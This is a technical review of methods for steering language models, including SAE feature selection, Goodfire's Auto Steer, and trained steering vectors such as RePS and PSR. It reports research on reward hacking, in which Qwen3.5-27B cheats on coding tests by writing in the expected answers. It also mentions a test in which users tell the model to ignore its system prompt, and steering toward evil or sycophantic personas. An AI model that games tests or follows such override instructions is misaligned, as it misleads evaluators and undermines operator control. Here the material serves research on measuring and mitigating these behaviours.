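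Guo and colleagues proved that data on activity and outputs, however plentiful, do not in general reveal a feature's effect. For example, if two coordinates of the activation are always equal, the data might contain the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The output could be x₁, x₂ or 3x₂ − 2x₁, since all three fit the data perfectly. Yet raising x₁ by 1 while holding x₂ fixed would change the output by 1, 0 or −2, respectively. Every correlation and ranking computed from these data is the same in all three cases, so none of them can determine the size of the effect or even its sign.

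The proof applies when the average edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed activations never varied. This was nearly always the case in the study's tests. Each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so their activations could differ along at most ten directions in a space with many thousands of dimensions. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more of the space, but anyone who can run an SAE on a model can usually compute gradients too, so there is little reason to rely on activity alone.

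The study covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An importance score computed from activities and outputs selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature, which had been suppressing the answer, raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, under a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

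The aggregate results are better evidence. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which fits a straight line to the output as a feature's score varies across prompts, did so in 17% to 35%.

The probe's figures look worse than guessing because it used only the last token of the prompt. For features that are never active there, it predicted no change, which the study counted as a wrong direction. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt mostly avoided this, but the sign of their prediction still differed from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases. The probe also overstated the size of effects. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering step.

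Attribution also chose more influential groups of features. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features by each of several rules and ablated them on held-out prompts. The features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28. They also had larger effects in 24 of the 28 than features chosen by differences between group averages, the rule closest to the activity ranking above, though the average difference on Gemma-2-2B was almost zero. Attribution therefore has an advantage over plain activity ranking, but a less uniform one than the probe results suggest. A larger effect also isn't always a better intervention, since it may come with unwanted changes.

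### Large steps

Attribution is a local, first-order estimate. It uses the slope of F at the current activation and assumes the slope stays constant throughout the edit, which becomes less plausible as the edit grows.

For very small steering steps, attribution matched the actual effect almost exactly and had the right sign for all 380 features tested, but these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Guo and colleagues then tried steps as large as the highest activity each feature had reached on the test prompts. For the features chosen by the importance score, the sign was still right in about 95% to 98% of cases, but the size was off by more than half in 4% to 24%, depending on the model. At five times that step, the size was off by more than half in 65% to 74% of cases.

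Attribution also ranked features less accurately as the steering steps grew. With steps of one standard deviation of the feature's score, it gave the top rank to the feature with the strongest actual effect per unit of steering in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations when the step equaled the feature's maximum activity, and in 5 when the step was five times that. Picking at random would succeed in about 3.

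Useful steering is often strong enough for these errors to matter. The AxBench example about natural selection used strengths between 0.2 and 1.2 times a concept's largest value and applied the vector throughout the response, whereas Guo and colleagues steered a single token. Attribution is therefore better for shortlisting features than for predicting what a strong intervention will do.

### Input features and output features

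Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, test each feature with a strong intervention, which avoids the local approximation. They distinguish input features, whose activity reflects particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely to come next.

Both definitions rely on the logit lens, which identifies the tokens a direction would make more likely if it were passed straight to the model's output. Arad and colleagues list the top 20 tokens for each feature. To compute the input score, they take the tokens that most strongly activate the feature and find the fraction that appear in its list.

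To get the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activity by ten times the largest feature activity on that prompt. They then find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, r the token's rank and p its probability, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p,

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. Since V is very large, the rank hardly matters for any token near the top, and the score is close to the probability that steering gives the token.

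Features rarely score high on both the input and output measures. In Gemma-2-2B, a layer-8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.822 but an output score of only 0.000005. Weak steering with it does nothing useful, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write fluently about a girl whose hair is a mess. Input features are most common in the first half of the model, and output features in the last third.

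Arad and colleagues removed SAE features with low output scores and measured how well the rest steered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, where SAE features had done poorly before.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
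| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original AxBench figures. Filtering multiplied the rerun's score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removes concepts from the test, because each AxBench concept is paired with one feature. The 0.546 is an average over only the concepts whose feature passed, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. Someone whose description matches only a low-scoring feature would learn from the filter only that the feature probably won't work.

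The output score also measures whether a feature promotes its own list of tokens, so it is better suited to a concept like "hair" than to flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary.

### Writing better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features by label, but they used users' tags from the Stack Exchange forums instead of labels written by language models. They treated each feature as a detector that predicts a tag when the feature is active on more than a set fraction of a post's tokens. For each pair of feature and tag, they tried 19 cutoffs for that fraction and measured the agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that the detector flags).

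They adjusted F1 so that it didn't depend on how common a tag was, and weighted it to penalize false alarms heavily. Users often leave out tags for subjects that a post mentions only in passing, so a detector that reacts to every mention would match the tags badly. Before picking the best matches, they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.

The resulting AxBench scores were close to LoRA's in several settings but below prompting's, largely because the steered answers were less fluent and less responsive to the question. On the concept rating alone, the gap with prompting mostly disappeared. For example, a model steered with a "China" feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction, which made the total zero.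 Steering with an "alcohol" feature worked better: when asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a reminder to drink responsibly.

Some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels.

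Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising because the rest of the selection depends on when features are active, and Guo and colleagues argue that activity can't establish an effect. The two results are compatible because features that match a human category very closely may often have an effect, even though activity doesn't guarantee one. It isn't clear how far this extends. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get good steering from Llama-3.1-8B with the same pipeline. Forum tags also mostly name subjects, so a request like "be less flattering" would need a dataset labeled for that behavior.

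### Combining similar features

All the methods so far score features one at a time, but an SAE may split one concept across several similar features. Some of them can rank low by activity even though they steer well. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the number of features in the edit from 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly and then leveled off or fell. They also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th, and some of these mixtures beat the top 100.

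Their remedy, neighbor-integrated feature selection, starts from any activity-based ranking. It takes the top feature, adds the features from a larger candidate pool whose directions are most similar to it, then repeats with the next feature until it has k features. It reduces each added neighbor's weight by multiplying it by the neighbor's highest cosine similarity to any of the core features.

On Llama-2-7B, starting from the ranking by average activity, this raised the success rate from 80.8% to 85.3% for reducing toxicity and from 59.7% to 62.7% for changing sentiment. Most other gains were between zero and two percentage points, and on the larger Gemma-3-12B one result fell from 67.2% to 67.0%. Fluency hardly changed.

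Features with similar directions don't always have similar labels. For the anger feature, the method added one labeled as profanity and strong negative emotions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.20. For the feature about values in relationships, it added one about programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. Either the labels are poor or the method sometimes adds irrelevant features, and the success rates can't show which.

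### Choosing by information

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses how often features are active instead of how strongly. Suppose a feature is active with probability p in texts that show the behavior and q in other texts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much one look at the feature reveals about which set a text came from:

j = E((p + q)/2) − ½E(p) − ½E(q),

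where E(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, j is about 0.15 bits. If the probabilities are equal, it is zero.

Morise adds up j over all features and searches for a steering vector that would bring the model's total close to that of the target texts. It builds the vector one feature at a time instead of simply ranking features by j, at each step choosing the feature that most reduces the predicted total given those already selected. It rejects candidates that would push activations too far from a reference set of ordinary text. To predict how a shift would change the features, it passes the shift back through the SAE's encoder. This accounts for how features overlap, but it doesn't measure the effect on the language model's output.

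The test asked models to write one question about a debate topic. Steering alone determined which of seven types it should be, such as a question about causes, implementation or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 31, a judge assigned an average of 95% of the outputs from Morise's method to the intended type, compared with 88% for an earlier SAE method that selects features by activity and 82% for prompting. At layer 20, Morise's method got 87% and the earlier one got 86%.

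The advantage over prompting is less certain than it looks. Prompting scored only 26% on one type of question, those about scope. Without that type, the averages are 95% for Morise's method and 91% for prompting. Morise also reported the best of 34 combinations of settings for each type of question, chosen on the same 200 topics used for the score, which favors steering.

In a separate safety experiment, a simpler version of the algorithm chose features to move responses away from harmful content. Of the ten most influential features, four were active on text about dangerous subjects or on phrases that signal agreement or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone searching the labels for "harmful" would probably not have picked those six.

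## Complete tools that turn a request into feature edits

Even with a good shortlist of features, someone still has to give each one a value and check how they work together. A few tools automate the whole process, turning a sentence such as "be more creative" into a finished set of edits. The main example is Auto Steer, which Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched in December 2024. It was part of Ember, a hosted service for editing two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

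### From "be more creative" to a list of edits

According to *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), Auto Steer takes a request such as "be more creative" and generates examples that show the behavior and examples that don't. It then searches Goodfire's SAE dictionary for features that distinguish the two groups, optimizes a value for each, and returns a short list of features with their values.

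A user can read the list and change it. An example in the documentation from Goodfire sets a formal-writing feature to 0.5 and a casual-writing feature to −0.3, and the usual range is −1 to 1. Users can also remove the edit to a single feature or save the whole list as a file. If each value is simply added to its feature, the basic edit gets one term per feature:

h' = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

The values need to be set together because the effects of similar features add up. Two features that point in almost the same direction, each set to 0.5, act much like one feature set to 1.

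Sprejer and colleagues don't say what the third step optimizes. If the objective rewarded only signs of creativity, the optimizer could keep raising the values until the text became incoherent. A penalty for incoherence would make it stop sooner.

The first step can go wrong too. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* documents the manual version of the search, in which users supply the two sets of conversations themselves. One example is meant to compare formal with informal conversation, but its informal reply to "Hi how are you?" begins "Arr my spirits be high". A search based on that pair could easily return features for pirates instead of informality.

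### Letting a language model pick from the labels

Ember also had a search over feature labels, which Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists alongside Auto Steer. A language model can read the labels that best match the request, pick a few features and give each one a strength.

Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a guide to an older version of the software, shows what such a model would have to choose from. A search for "talk like a pirate" returned five features. The first three were about playing a pirate, pirate language, and pirates in fiction. The fourth was for mentions of rum, and the fifth for the model's turn to speak while playing an expert. A language model would probably discard the last two, but the labels don't show which of the first three would make the edited model talk like a pirate and which would make it talk about pirates. A search for "be more creative" has the same problem,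 because features for imaginative prose and for discussions of creativity can have very similar labels.

### The first test

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argues that editing features can be much more powerful than methods such as prompting alone. The first test of Auto Steer, a week-long project in January 2025, gave that claim little support. It used 10 requests, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts each, on both of Ember's Llama models. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behavior, where a behavior score of 3 meant no change.

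The test compared Auto Steer with three alternatives. The first added the request to the end of the prompt, and the second combined this with Auto Steer. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B read the labels of the ten features that best matched the request, then chose three and set a strength for each.

Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, and overall it changed behavior no more than the plain prompt did. Combining the two changed behavior the most, by about 0.4 points, but still lowered coherence. On the 70B model, the language-model picker generally beat Auto Steer on both behavior and coherence. This is a little surprising, because the picker saw only labels, while Auto Steer used evidence about when features are active. One possible reason is that the picker changed only three features, which may have made its edit gentler. With only ten requests, the result is suggestive at best.

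The clearest failure came from a request to be more creative. Asked for a story about a magical forest, the unsteered model wrote about whispering trees and golden fireflies. With Auto Steer, the model repeated words associated with creativity instead of writing creatively. Its story began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas thoughts flowing ideas" and went on in the same way.

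At least two explanations are plausible. The search may have picked features for the vocabulary of creativity, which would separate the two groups of examples if the creative ones often mentioned ideas or imagination. Or the features may have been suitable but applied far too strongly, since strong steering often makes a model repeat itself. Running the same edit at lower strengths would help distinguish these explanations. If strength was the problem, the story should become readable and still be more inventive than usual. If the features were wrong, the result would probably be an ordinary story that mentions ideas a lot.

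### The test on exam questions

The second test, which Sprejer and colleagues published in February 2026, also measured whether the steered model could still answer questions correctly. It used 14 requests, including "funny", "concise and direct" and "misleading and ambiguous", and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three for each subject. The models reasoned in writing before answering, which gave GPT-4o-mini text to rate for coherence and behavior, each out of 5. To rate behavior, GPT-4o-mini first broke each request into a weighted checklist.

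| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

This time Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than with prompting on the 8B model and 13.5 points lower on the 70B model. Coherence on the 8B model was less than half what it was with prompting.

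The prompting baseline looks weak, however. On the 70B model, asking for the behavior raised its score by only 0.02 points. Some scores had little room to rise, such as "professional", where exam answers already scored about 4.9. But the scores for humor and emotion started near 1, and a model of this size can usually be funny when asked. A better prompt might have matched Auto Steer's behavior scores.

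Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from how steering changes activations, not from the requested behaviors. They base this partly on the finding that prompting for the same behaviors left accuracy intact. But the prompted models barely changed their behavior, so they may have stayed accurate by mostly ignoring the request, which weakens the argument. The combined method on the 8B model is better evidence. It produced more of the requested behavior than Auto Steer alone and also answered more questions correctly, so the loss of accuracy isn't simply a result of showing more of the behavior.

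The damage varied a lot between requests. On the 8B model, steering for humor reduced accuracy to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4. Steering it to be "educational and accessible" reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about chance for four-option questions, even though clear explanations shouldn't prevent correct answers. Some of these losses may come from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge, because the test counted a response as wrong if it didn't mark its final answer in the required format. Responses with this fault tended to be incoherent.

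Goodfire had already seen strong steering introduce factual errors. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, it turns up a pirate feature by hand while the model describes the Andromeda Galaxy. The pirate style takes over at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts are still right, but at 1 many are wrong, and some of the measurements are in nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim is false, yet the judge still gives a high score because it rates only coherence and pirate style. This is an example of a wider problem, in which an edit scores well without doing what the user intended.

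Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a lower strength might keep much of the behavior with fewer side effects. They tested one company's tool on one family of models, and only on multiple-choice questions. Auto Steer beat prompting on behavior in the second test but not in the first, and the reason is unclear because the tests used different tasks and scoring scales, and Goodfire updated its software after the first one.

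### Adding an optimizer to the picker

In the first test, the language model chose the strengths without seeing their effects. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue had a language model choose the features but used an optimizer to set their strengths. Their system steers Llama 3.1 8B using Goodfire's SAE, which has 65,536 features. The system is meant to improve the model's performance on a task, so the "request" is a set of example questions.

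Claude Sonnet 4 reads 24 of these questions and writes ten pieces of advice on how to answer them. A label search finds the two closest features for each piece of advice, 20 in total. The optimizer then looks for a good weight between −0.3 and 0.3 for each feature. It runs 100 trials, measures accuracy on up to 500 training questions in each, and uses earlier results to choose the next weights to try. The system stops poor trials early and keeps the best three sets of weights for testing on new questions.

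The label search can choose irrelevant features. For a task that asks whether a product review is positive, it returned a feature for software bugs and two for recommendation systems, probably because it matched words in the advice without accounting for their meaning. The optimizer can offset such mistakes by giving these features a weight near zero, although 100 trials is few for tuning 20 weights at once.

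The steered versions beat the unsteered model on new questions from a common-sense test, in which the model fills a blank with one of two options. They also did much better than versions whose optimizer was given 20 random features, which suggests that the labels carried useful information. However, the paper lists only one random set, so luck may account for some of the gap. Two of the three steered versions beat the baseline on a logic task. Steering brought little improvement on the review task, but the model already got about 94% of those questions right.

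The weights tuned on English common-sense questions also helped clearly in Portuguese and somewhat in Japanese and Chinese. This makes it less likely that the optimizer just found quirks of the English wording.

The three tasks all have answer keys, but a request like "be more creative" does not. A judge's rating could replace accuracy, but the optimizer would then favor whatever the judge happened to reward. Each request would also need its own search, which would take up to 50,000 answers if every trial ran to the end.

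### Agents that run their own experiments

A more capable picker could investigate the features itself instead of trusting their labels. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on this, including versions of Claude, GPT and Kimi. Each agent had to find the best single feature in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-9B for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or real-estate listings. The agent wrote its own test sentences and checked which features became active.

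The agents were good at finding features that respond to a concept. The best one, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts that express the concept from texts that don't, against 98.9 for reference features chosen by experts. They did much worse at finding features that steer. To measure this, a judge rated how strongly an answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. With T for the average rating,

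steering score = 100 × (T_steered − the larger of T_unsteered and T_random) / 4,

where T_random comes from steering in a random direction, and negative results count as zero. The expert features averaged 57.8, which is a gain of about 2.3 points on the judge's scale. The best agent, Grok 4.6, averaged 31.5, or about 1.3 points.

The setup accounts for at least part of this gap, which Tan and colleagues treat as a shortcoming of the agents. The agents could measure when a feature was active but couldn't steer with it before submitting their choice, so they chose by activity alone, which is an unreliable guide to a feature's effect. In one search for a Portuguese feature, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one that was only weakly active on Portuguese text but steered slightly better than the expert's choice (88.8 against 85.0). Letting agents try each candidate on a few prompts would probably close some of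 the gap.

The agents also made mistakes that more access wouldn't necessarily fix. In another Portuguese search, Claude Opus 5 wrote matched sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with it produced no Portuguese. The same model did better on the concept "cat". It noticed that a promising feature was also active on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it for detecting the letters rather than the concept.

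### What is still available

Goodfire has deprecated the SAE demo interface and API through which people used Auto Steer, according to a notice that has been on its website since February 2026. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents its current product, Silico, a platform with an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The product page doesn't mention Auto Steer. Access to Silico is by request, and *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives a price of $1,000 a month per seat for enterprise customers.

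The SAEs behind Auto Steer, which Goodfire released openly for both Llama models, are still public. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring SAE features, announced initial support for the 70B one in its *fall update*. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes finding features from contrasting examples and steering with them in Qwen models. Someone could build a similar tool today, but it might not reproduce the results of either test, because it could generate different examples or set feature values differently from Goodfire's tool.

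## Training an intervention for one behavior at a time

Another approach is to train the intervention on examples of the described behavior. A language model writes responses that fit the description, and gradient descent adjusts the intervention until the target model is likely to produce them. The target model's weights stay fixed. In contrast, averaging activations or searching an SAE gives a direction without checking what the model will write when someone adds it.

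### The loss for a single vector

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that include each concept. Let x be an instruction and y a response to it, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adds a vector v to the activations at one layer and measures

L(v) = −Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where p_v is the probability that the steered model gives each token of the response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the steered model would probably have written the same response. Training uses the gradient to move v a short way in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with other responses. For a model with two billion weights, v has only about two thousand numbers.

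Suppose one response begins "Your essay is weak", and the unsteered model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.02. The words add 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 3.91 to the loss, so about four-fifths of the loss comes from "weak". Training therefore acts mostly on words the unsteered model was unlikely to write.

This simplest version performed badly at first. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, it scored 0.001 on AxBench, compared with 0.178 for difference in means. But Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, got 0.568 with the same loss. They tuned the training settings over 72 runs and made training more stable by repeatedly drawing a new steering strength at random. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also report that training only at a strength of 1 doesn't produce effective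 vectors. One likely reason is that AxBench applies the vector at other strengths, which weren't used in training.

### Detecting and steering with one direction

ReFT-r1 adds a second job. Its vector w, which has length 1, must also detect the concept. Each token gets a detection score a_i = max(0, h_i · w), and during training the strength of the edit depends on the k highest scores in the text:

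h_i' = h_i + (average of the k highest scores) × w.

If four tokens score 5, 3, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2, the top two scores average 4, so the edit adds 4w to every token's activation. The loss is the one above plus a penalty on the scores outside the top k, here 0.5 and 0, to limit how many tokens score high. After training, the user chooses the strength as in the basic edit.

ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as difference in means, with an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it) of 0.938 against 0.942. But the detection part seems to add little to steering. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a similar vector without it and got 0.504 and 0.633 on the two Gemma-2 models, almost the same as ReFT-r1's AxBench scores.

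### Preference pairs

The plain loss only tells training what to make more likely. RePS, the method that Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced, also uses an ordinary response to the same instruction. Call the response with the concept y⁺ and the ordinary one y⁻, with n⁺ and n⁻ tokens. RePS computes

Δ = (β/n⁺) log p_v(y⁺ | x) − (1/n⁻) log p_v(y⁻ | x)

and minimizes −log σ(Δ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This rewards the steered model for preferring y⁺ to y⁻. The weight β is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for y⁻ exceeds its log-probability for y⁺, or 1 if that is larger. If the two log-probabilities are −40 and −100, β is 60.

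An earlier method, BiPO, measured both responses against the unsteered model, which discouraged large departures from it. RePS drops that comparison because steering is often meant to produce text the unsteered model would almost never write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

RePS also trains the same vector to suppress the behavior. It removes any positive component along v from the activations, then rewards the model for preferring the ordinary response.

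| Single vector trained with | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 | – |
| Plain loss | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.547 |

These are AxBench scores, at layer 20 for the Gemma-2 models and on a smaller set of 100 concepts for Gemma-3. The gain over the plain loss is fairly small, and Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand where it comes from. The weighting may partly explain why the gain isn't larger. When β is 60, the first term dominates, so RePS behaves much like the plain loss with a slight push away from the ordinary response.

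A request to "be less flattering" is closer to suppression. On Gemma-3-27B, RePS vectors scored 1.031 at keeping a concept out of the answer, compared with 0.940 for the plain loss and 1.258 for prompting. The plain loss did slightly better than RePS on the Gemma-2 models. But when users told the model to ignore its system prompt, in a test with 20 rule-like concepts, prompting scored 0.275 on the 27B model and RePS scored 0.734.

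### Promoting some completions and suppressing others

RePS depends on the difference between two responses, so it can succeed by changing either one. Another option is to give each kind of text its own loss. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* by adapting a method from Dunefsky and Cohan. They wanted to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on coding tests, such as by writing the expected answers into its program. They collected 108 passages in which the model committed to cheating, and paired each with six short completions in which it chose an honest solution.

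Honest completions get the plain loss. The loss for a cheating completion is

L₋(v) = −Σ log(1 − p_v(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})),

which falls as its tokens become less likely. For each completion, the training objective adds max(0, L − m)², where L is that completion's loss and m is a target. A completion stops affecting v once its loss falls below m.

Without the target, training could push some examples so far that the model becomes incoherent. The suppression loss seems especially likely to cause this, because a token with probability 0.999 adds 6.9 to the loss, while one with probability 0.3 adds only 0.36. Near-certain tokens are often word endings or parts of stock phrases, which means much of the loss comes from ordinary language rather than from the decision to cheat.

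Meek and colleagues also trained each vector with the same operation they would later use to apply it. One version adds the vector to the activation, and another caps the activation's component along the vector, which changes nothing unless that component exceeds a threshold. The version that adds the vector eliminated cheating in their main coding test.

### Imitating what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether a prompt affects every token equally, as a fixed steering vector does. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

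They first let the model answer a question with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in the prompt. Then they ran the model over that same answer twice, once with the instruction and once without it. At each token,

Δ_i = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it).

Both runs contain the same answer, so the difference between them comes from the instruction, not from the answer's wording or length. This isolates the instruction's effect better than taking the difference between the averages of two different sets of answers.

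The size of Δ_i varied a lot between tokens. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, and close to zero at many other tokens.

A fixed vector can't match this pattern. Suppose a prompt would push five tokens by 6, 0, 0, 6 and 0. The single strength that minimizes squared error is the average, 2.4, which is too weak for the two tokens the prompt would push and disturbs the three it would leave unchanged. Raising the strength to 6 matches those two tokens but disturbs the other three even more, which may be one reason strong steering damages fluency.

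PSR replaces the fixed strength with one that it computes from the activation itself:

h' = h + α g(h) v, with g(h) = max(0, h · w + b).

Training fits v, w and b. The function g estimates how strongly to push at each token, and its value can be zero. The number α sets the overall strength. During training, α is the judge's score for how strongly the answer shows the trait, so g doesn't have to account for some answers being more sycophantic than others. After training, the user can choose α.

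There are two ways to train PSR. One minimizes the squared difference between the activations PSR produces and the ones the prompt produces, at the edited layer and all later layers. The other uses the plain loss, without comparing activations. PSR can edit a single layer or every layer, with separate values of v, w and b for each layer.

For each persona trait, Heyman and Vandeputte took 1,000 prompted answers from the persona-vectors pipeline and applied its usual trait and coherence filters. PSR is therefore trained to imitate the prompt only where the prompt worked, which is how it can outperform the prompt.

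### Personas and instructions

The persona test used three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To make the comparison fair, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared trait scores out of 100. All the trained methods in this table were trained to match activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
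|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helped on every model when steering one layer, but fixed vectors did about as well as PSR when steering all layers. Most of the improvement that lets PSR match prompting therefore comes from editing more layers. This may be because later layers partly correct the pattern of activations that a fixed vector produces. At the layer where it acts, a single fixed vector leaves the activations less like the prompted ones than no steering does. All three tests increase a bad trait, so they don't show how well PSR would reduce flattery.

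Varying the strength mattered much more for instructions about format, such as answering in lowercase or avoiding commas. These scores are the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, and every trained method used the plain loss.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
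| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A fixed vector barely helped on three of the four models. This makes sense for a request such as putting the answer in quotation marks, which needs strong steering at the beginning and end and none in between. Combining single-layer PSR with the prompt worked better than the prompt alone on all four models, reaching 83.2% to 93.1%, although coherence usually fell slightly.

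Matching activations worked worse than the plain loss in most of these tests. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch, which suggests that the prompt's effect doesn't lie along one direction. A single vector also can't represent the number in "include three sections". Without instructions of that kind, all-layer PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

PSR beat prompting overall on AxBench because it included the concept more often. On Gemma-2-2B, the average concept rating was 1.06 for PSR and 0.72 for prompting, but PSR's answers were rated less relevant to the question (1.43, compared with 1.76 for prompting). On Gemma-2-9B, single-layer PSR was no better than a fixed vector, with both scoring about 0.90.

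Heyman and Vandeputte say that PSR can't yet replace prompting in general, because they trained it on single instructions, not full system prompts. PSR also needs a prompt that produces the behavior, so, like the persona-vectors pipeline, it fails when the model refuses.

### What each new behavior costs

AxBench's generated training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost under a cent. Computation accounts for most of the cost. Difference in means only requires running the model forward over the examples, whereas training also requires gradients, many passes over the data, and choices about step size and duration. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists this extra tuning as a drawback of learned methods, along with vectors that are harder to interpret.

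Some of the tuning has to be done only once. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran their search once for each combination of model and method, with 168 runs for the larger models, and reused the settings for every concept. But the search for a good strength has to be repeated for every vector, and according to Bao and colleagues it can take hundreds of sampled responses each time. They avoid this search by training the strength α and the vector v together. Their analysis shows that a larger learning rate for one requires a proportionally smaller rate for the other. Researchers can tune these rates once for a given layer and use them for all later behaviors.

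Trained methods also tend to need more examples. Yang and colleagues reduced the size of the training sets and measured how much of its full effect each method kept. With only a few examples, difference in means kept a relatively large share, while ReFT-r1 and all-layer PSR needed more data to approach their full effect. But the full effect of difference in means was much smaller, so keeping a larger share of it doesn't make it the better choice when examples are scarce.

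### What the training text decides

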